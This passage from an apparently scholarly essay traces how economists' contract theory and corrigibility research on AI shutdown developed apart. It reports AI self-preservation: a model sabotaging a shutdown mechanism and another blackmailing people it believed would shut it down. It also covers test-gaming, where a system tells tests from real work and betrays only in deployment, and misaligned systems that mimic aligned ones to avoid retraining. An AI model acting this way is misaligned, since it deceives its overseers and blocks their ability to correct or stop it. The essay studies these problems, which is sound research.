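Naudé's survey cited Omohundro, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* and the Berkeley paper on cooperative learning, but not the corrigibility paper. He also cited "Taylor, 2016" for a remark about how hard it is to capture human concerns in a utility function, but his reference list identifies that source as an article about African development. He probably meant Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher who wrote about limited optimization that year.

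He argued that existing AI systems were confined to narrow tasks, so concerns about alignment might become somewhat less urgent. This conclusion was soon outdated, as two years later economists were writing about AI agents that carry out long plans and resist being shut down.

| Work on control | Economist involved | Corrigibility research cited |
|---|---|---|
| Gans, 2017 | Joshua Gans | *The Off-Switch Game*, but not the corrigibility paper |
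| Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018 | Gillian Hadfield | Both |
| Miller and colleagues, 2020 | James Miller | Neither |
| Korinek and Balwit, 2022 | Anton Korinek | Neither |
| Naudé, 2023 | Wim Naudé | Neither |
| *An Economy of AI Agents*, 2025 | Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh | A 2017 paper, evidently *The Off-Switch Game*, in its discussion of shutdown |

Corrigibility researchers and economists therefore neglected each other's work, though not always out of ignorance. Hadfield had discussed the corrigibility paper in 2018, so she knew of it when she and Koh wrote about shutdown, but they did not cite it.

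### The NBER handbook and AI agents

Hadfield and the MIT economist Koh wrote *An Economy of AI Agents* for an NBER handbook on transformative AI edited by Korinek. In their September 2025 draft, they said economists had "largely focused on AI as a tool" and listed work on adoption, jobs and the wider economy. They had removed that sentence by December, but the chapter is still mostly a list of questions they want economists to take up.

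One question is whether AI agents will let people change the agents' preferences. Hadfield and Koh point to tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and an Anthropic model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. They don't model this behavior, but they suggest that economists could adapt existing work on people who choose their own preferences to study how an agent's preferences change.

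They also leave the question of hidden action open. Designers might build AI agents with no wish to shirk, but nobody can fully inspect an agent's goals, and AI agents may be able to cheat in ways that people can't detect. The rent in the contractor example could therefore disappear or return in a form that is harder to measure.

In the chapter, Hadfield and Koh consider giving AI agents something they could lose, by making them legal persons with assets that a court could seize. In the contractor example, the fine of 10 removed the whole rent. The threat of seizure might do the same for an AI agent if it valued its assets and could not hide them. Hadfield and Koh also warn about letting people choose how their agents bargain. An owner gains from an agent that refuses to accept less than $80 of a $100 surplus, but if both owners choose such agents, there is no deal. Miller and colleagues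 had used the same numbers for systems that alter themselves.

The September draft also describes a 2023 model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some machines copy themselves faster than they should, and buyers cannot reliably identify them. Those machines take over, until the economy consists of AI producing more AI and people consume nothing. People lose control in this model because information about the machines is hidden, even though no machine plans to resist its owner.

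### Newer models of delegation and contracts

Economic theory "has only recently started" to study misaligned agents directly, according to *Friend or Foe* (2025). It describes a 2024 paper by Eric Chen, Alexis Ghersengorin and Sami Petersen about an AI system that can't remember earlier tasks or tell a test from real work. Suppose 99 tasks in 100 are tests, and betrayal gains the system 100 during real work but loses it 10 during a test. Betrayal is then worth 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 10 = −8.9 on average, so the system behaves. If it still betrays with probability 0.05 per test, it has less than a 1 percent chance of passing 100 tests. Unlike the system in the earlier example of deferred betrayal, this one doesn't know when the valuable task has arrived. A system that can recognize tests could pass them all and betray only during real work.

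*Friend or Foe* models a designer who asks an AI for advice without knowing whether it wants to help or to do harm. A harmful AI can lie, but its lies must fit what the designer considers possible, so the designer can limit the damage by restricting the information the AI receives and the decisions it influences.

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) study badly designed training. They point out that an image classifier has to learn to tell cases apart as well as choose a label for each one. Engineers often train it by penalizing some errors more than others. This improves its choice of labels but can reduce its incentive to learn, much as a bonus for one task can harm another in Holmström and Milgrom's model. David Autor is best known for his research on jobs, so economists can move between that subject and AI training.

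Computer scientists are also doing more work on contract design for AI. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies an agent whose beliefs about the world are wrong. If the contractor thought that careful work raised the chance of success only from 0.4 to 0.6, the bonus would have to be 10/0.2 = 50 instead of 25. Since the chance with careful work is really 0.8, the company would pay 40 on average instead of 20. The paper's method starts from a finite list of models that the agent might have and learns which one fits the agent's behavior.

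*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) objects that classic models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. The newer work relaxes that assumption, usually by giving the principal a list of possible biases or beliefs. These models still don't cover Carlier and Davidson's main concern in 2020, a principal who has never thought of the harmful action.

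### What delayed contact?

One reason, according to economists themselves, is that they were studying something else. Gans said this in 2018, as did Hadfield and Koh in their September draft. In slides for the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, Korinek (2026), *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, wrote that economists had thought a lot about AI as a calculator or adviser but had "barely begun thinking" about AI to which people delegate decisions. Gans also argued in 2018 that the usual models are poorly suited to an agent that can take what it wants, because they assume that everyone gains by taking part in a market.

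It is reasonable to infer that venues played a role. Soares and colleagues presented the corrigibility paper at an AI workshop, while Gans, Korinek and Naudé circulated theirs through economic research networks. Gans, Miller, Korinek and Naudé all cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but that book came out before the corrigibility paper, so economists who entered the subject through it and followed its references would not have found the paper.

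There is less evidence that economists stayed away because the topic lacked standing. Publicity may have helped, since Gans mentioned a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom in 2015 and, in 2018, the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. But none of these economists reports having avoided the topic out of embarrassment, and Hanson and Miller wrote about advanced AI well before it was fashionable. Respectability also seems not to have been enough to attract others, since Gans's NBER paper drew only three citations.

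A lack of systems to study cannot explain the whole delay either. Contract theorists often work without data, and both Gans and Hadfield wrote about control in 2017, when no AI system could have seriously resisted shutdown. The arrival of capable agents more plausibly explains why the work multiplied after 2023. Hadfield and Koh begin from products that OpenAI released in 2025, and they could cite experiments on resistance to shutdown that did not exist when Gans was writing. The documented reasons Gans and Hadfield took up the subject are more personal. Gans had to comment on Bostrom's talk, and Hadfield had a coauthor who worked on off switches.

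## Whether contract theory changed later corrigibility work

In 2018 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield gave corrigibility researchers several economic ideas to try, including control rights, signaling and buying out an old reward function. If the neglected economics held answers to the shutdown problem, researchers who used it should have found some of them. But most later work on shutdown did not use it, so that work is only a weak test of whether the economics could have helped.

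### Citations after 2018

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) restated the problem for decision theorists. He proved that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions, such as being able to compare any two outcomes, will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. Suppose an agent's goal is to discover facts. To be of much use, it should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. If it expects to be shut down before tomorrow's work, it will give up today's 50 facts to delay the shutdown by a day, and a more patient agent will give up more.

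Thornley cites the two 2016 papers by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on games between a human and a robot, and Korinek and Balwit's paper comparing paying agents with designing them. Thornley's paper gets grade 0 because it cites neither the 2018 paper on incomplete contracting nor the standard works on agency.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues came closer to economics in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI system knows. They cite Crawford and Sobel on costless messages and prove one theorem by applying a result about players with common interests from a 2010 article in *Games and Economic Behavior*.

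They found that if the assistant can report everything it has observed to the human, it can always leave the decision to her without any loss. If it can send only a few different messages, adding one more can change its best policy from always waiting for her to almost never waiting. The extra message makes new joint plans possible, and the best of these may have the assistant act alone in most cases.

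This is the economics of information, and everyone in the model wants the same thing. The paper cites nothing on principals and agents and gets grade 0. It also counts against the idea that researchers cite agency theory once they model the human as a second player, because this paper does so without citing it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) is the third paper that cites no work on contracts or agency, although it has 26 references and builds directly on the off-switch game.

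Several other works are not graded here, but they give some idea of what the field focuses on. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) treats the human's response as a fixed part of the environment. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), which draws on work by Max Harms, proposes training systems with "simulated principals", though using the word "principal" does not amount to using contract theory. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a recent method for testing whether AI agents accept shutdown, cites Soares and colleagues and three works by Thornley.

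Citing agency theory became more common in research on value alignment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Holmström and Milgrom, Laffont and Martimort, and the 2018 paper in its discussion of badly specified rewards. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* goes further, saying that the economic framework underpins cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, although its inventors had cited agency theory to explain how their problem differed. Such citations did not become normal in the three graded papers on shutdown.

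### Obedience by design

Nayebi's paper shows that a researcher can make considerable progress on corrigibility without contract theory. It gives an agent five goals in strict order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights on the higher goals are so large that success at the task can never make up for violating one of them.

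Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights are 43 for waiting, 30 for the switch, 22 for truth, 21 for caution and 1 for the task. Acting without approval changes the score for waiting from +1 to −1, which lowers the agent's total score by 86. It can't gain anything on the switch, because waiting already leaves the switch alone. It could gain at most 85 elsewhere (44 from truth, 21 from caution and 20 from the task), so it waits.

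A programmer can set weights this large without spending anything, unlike an employer who pays a bonus. Nayebi also covers the requirement that successors obey, which had no counterpart in models of managers and owners. The agent's successors are corrigible because the model defines launching a new program as copying the five goals into it. That is a reasonable choice for a designer, but it assumes the hard part, which is getting the agent to pass on those goals.

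An economist would probably ask how well anyone can measure the five goals. Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation stays small if the learned scores are nearly right in every possible situation and the agent plans almost perfectly. Holmström and Milgrom's work gives a reason to worry about the first condition, because weighting an imperfect measure heavily rewards an agent for finding the cases where the measure is wrong. Soares and colleagues had made much the same point about penalties. Nayebi presents the result as a framework and says it is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

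### The cost of leaving something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Simon Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell took one part of the 2018 paper further, asking when it is harmful to give a powerful system an objective that omits something. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only J of them (J < L). Because resources are limited, the robot cannot keep increasing every attribute forever.

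Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward it only for revenue and engagement. The designers' utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The robot is rewarded for revenue and engagement, so it raises them evenly at the expense of the other two. The total climbs to 20, when all four are at 5. The robot keeps going because its own objective is still rising, and it stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 and the other two at zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

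The loss in this example is limited, but the main theorem allows for much worse. It applies when pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for the human, for instance because each attribute brings less and less benefit compared with the resources it uses. In such a world, a robot pursuing any objective that leaves something out will eventually push the human's utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds, meaning that if every incomplete objective has this effect, the world must be of this kind.

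Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell borrow economists' reasons why nobody can write a complete contract, and they call their model an incomplete principal-agent problem. Their theorem is new, and the paper gets grade 2. The nearest older result is Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, which they do not cite. That model's remedy, a weaker bonus, would not help here because the robot has no other interest to weigh against the reward. Halving every reward in its objective would not change its behavior.

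They cite Shavell's 1980 article on damages for the cost of drafting contracts, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had done. The same article is the source of the theory of overreliance, which explains why an indifferent agent will spend nothing to keep its shutdown button working. AI researchers had cited the most relevant piece of economics by 2018, but for a different point, and nobody appears to have connected overreliance to the shutdown button.

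Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the human intervene at regular intervals, either to send a new objective or to switch the robot off. If the robot may ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, the human's safest choice is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. If the robot wastes no resources, she can reward the attributes that currently matter most to her and change the objective when others come to matter more. In the example, she would intervene when the total reaches 20, gaining 4.

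This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast the human reacts, and doesn't obstruct her. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on the need to prevent obstruction. Their own model shows what correction is worth to the human, but it assumes the robot is corrigible.

### What became of the 2018 proposals

None of the later shutdown papers described here develops signaling, control rights or buyouts into a model of a system that resists correction. Garber and colleagues treat the assistant's request for approval as a kind of message, because the human learns something from it about what the assistant has seen. But the assistant shares the human's goals, so the message cannot serve the purpose of the signaling proposal, which was to reveal whether a system is misaligned.

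A small example suggests why that proposal is hard to develop. Suppose designers give a system extra computing power, worth 5 to it, whenever it asks for human input on an important decision. On average, an aligned system loses 1 from being overruled and a misaligned one loses 10. Only the aligned system asks, so designers can tell them apart. Now suppose the misaligned system expects its designers to retrain it once they identify it, a loss of 50. It will ask as well, because it then loses only 5 overall. A misaligned system that fails the test may lose everything it wants, which is much more than the higher salary a job applicant loses by failing to get a degree.

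The proposal about control rights raised the question of how a human's knowledge affects a system's behavior. Garber and colleagues later studied how that knowledge affects deference, but they reached the question by relaxing the assumptions of the off-switch game and do not cite the 2018 paper.

### Contracts with the AI as a party

The work closest to a buyout is *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. The paper begins with an AI system that is roughly as capable as people and has interests of its own. If the system's goals overlap 40 percent with those of the company that owns it, the company would prefer a system with an overlap of 80 percent, so it has reason to switch off or reprogram the one it has. The system expects this and resists, and people respond with more force. The paper models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which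 each side does best by disabling the other, although both would be better off if neither did.

They reject several obvious remedies. Threatening the system with punishment adds little, because it already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be shut down is hard to promise credibly as systems grow more capable, and it benefits one side only at the other's expense. A single comprehensive peace agreement would be unenforceable, because a successful violation would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit.

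Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People and AI systems could then make many small trades, such as computing power in return for a cure for a cancer, and each side would have a growing reason to keep the other around.

Suppose peace without trade is worth 50 to each side. A side that attacks a peaceful partner gets 70 and leaves the other with nothing. If both attack, each gets 20. Attacking is therefore better whatever the other side does. If future trade is worth another 50 to each side, peace is worth 100, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because 20 is more than nothing. So trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the system becomes capable enough that a successful attack is worth 110 to it, trade no longer protects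 people.

People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue from comparative advantage that even a system that is better at everything may pay people to do some tasks so that it can spend its time on more valuable ones. This argument is weaker if the system can easily copy itself, because a person cannot charge more for an hour's work than it costs to run another copy that does the same work.

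Their proposal uses contracts in a new way, but it gives up part of what corrigibility researchers wanted. A system that people can switch off whenever they like cannot count on future trade, so a promise of trade is most convincing when people limit their own power to shut the system down. Soares and colleagues wanted a system that would accept correction without getting anything in return.

### Using termination as an incentive

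*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, November 2026) applies contract theory much more directly and reaches the shutdown problem by starting from economics. It studies personal AI agents that keep their memory and accounts for months. The owner cannot observe an agent's effort but can pay a bonus for verified success and can end the relationship. This is a grade 3 use of the economics, although the paper is about performance and draws on corrigibility research only for safety constraints.

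Su's main theorem concerns how much the agent values the future. Let u_H be what the agent gains per period from careful work, u_L what it gains from careless work, and δ the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. When careless work pays more in the short run, the agent works carefully if

δ ≥ (u_L − u_H)/u_L.

In the contractor example, a bonus of 20 was too small because careful work was worth 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 to the contractor and careless work was worth 8. If carelessness ends the relationship, the same bonus is enough for a contractor with a δ of at least 0.25. The formula assumes that carelessness always ends the relationship and careful work always preserves it, which is too simple when success depends partly on luck.

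The threat of ending the relationship works because the agent would lose its future in the job. At a δ of 0.25, that future is worth 2, exactly what the agent could gain by being careless once. At 0.9 it is worth 54, so the agent would give up as much as 54 to stop its owner from ending the relationship. Thornley had shown that more patient agents will give up more to avoid shutdown, and Su's model relies on patience to make the agent work. Su acknowledges that a design of this kind has to limit incentives for self-preservation.

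Su also ran 240 trials with two language models. Describing incentives in the prompt made no detectable difference to their success. A policy that gave them more resources raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60 to 100 percent, at almost five times the cost. More resources would help even a model that rewards did not influence, so the trials are not evidence that a model will work harder to avoid termination.

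| Work | Grade | What the economics contributed | Result about shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | 2 | Reasons why objectives are incomplete | A measure of what correction is worth, if the robot allows it |
| *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* | 0 | A theorem on common interests, from outside contract theory | More information or messages can reduce deference |
| Salib and Goldstein | None given | Contracts as a way to make promises credible | A case for trading with a system that might resist |
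| Su | 3 | Hidden effort and repeated contracts | The threat of termination gives the agent a reason to resist it |
| Thornley | 0 | None from contract theory | Patient agents pay more to avoid or cause shutdown |
| Nayebi | 0 | None | Obedience follows if designers can set and measure the goals |

The January 2026 paper that renamed scheming as moral hazard and adverse selection added new terms but no result about shutdown. The works in the table contain new results or proposals, but none uses contract theory to produce an agent that accepts correction.

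### What might have changed in 2015

An economist could have helped Soares and colleagues recognize overreliance in their correcting term and consider a lump sum as a partial repair. This would have saved them some work, but they found the failures themselves and reported them in the same paper.

The lack of input from contract theory more plausibly delayed work on what happens when the robot knows something the human doesn't. "The Off-Switch Game" (2016) assumed that the human knows whatever the robot knows about the proposed action. Economists who study delegation usually assume that the agent knows more than the person delegating, so a coauthor from that field would probably have questioned this immediately. Garber and colleagues published their analysis of the game without this assumption eight years later. Contract theory would not have given them their results, because their players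 share a goal, but it might have led someone to study the problem sooner.

Contract theory could also have led researchers in a less useful direction. Thornley suggests looking for agents that violate one of the theorems' conditions, and one candidate is the condition that an agent can compare any two outcomes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies this idea to shutdown. Agents in standard contract models can compare any two outcomes, because a company could not otherwise predict how they would respond to a bonus. A researcher who started with those models would have had little reason to consider agents with incomplete preferences.
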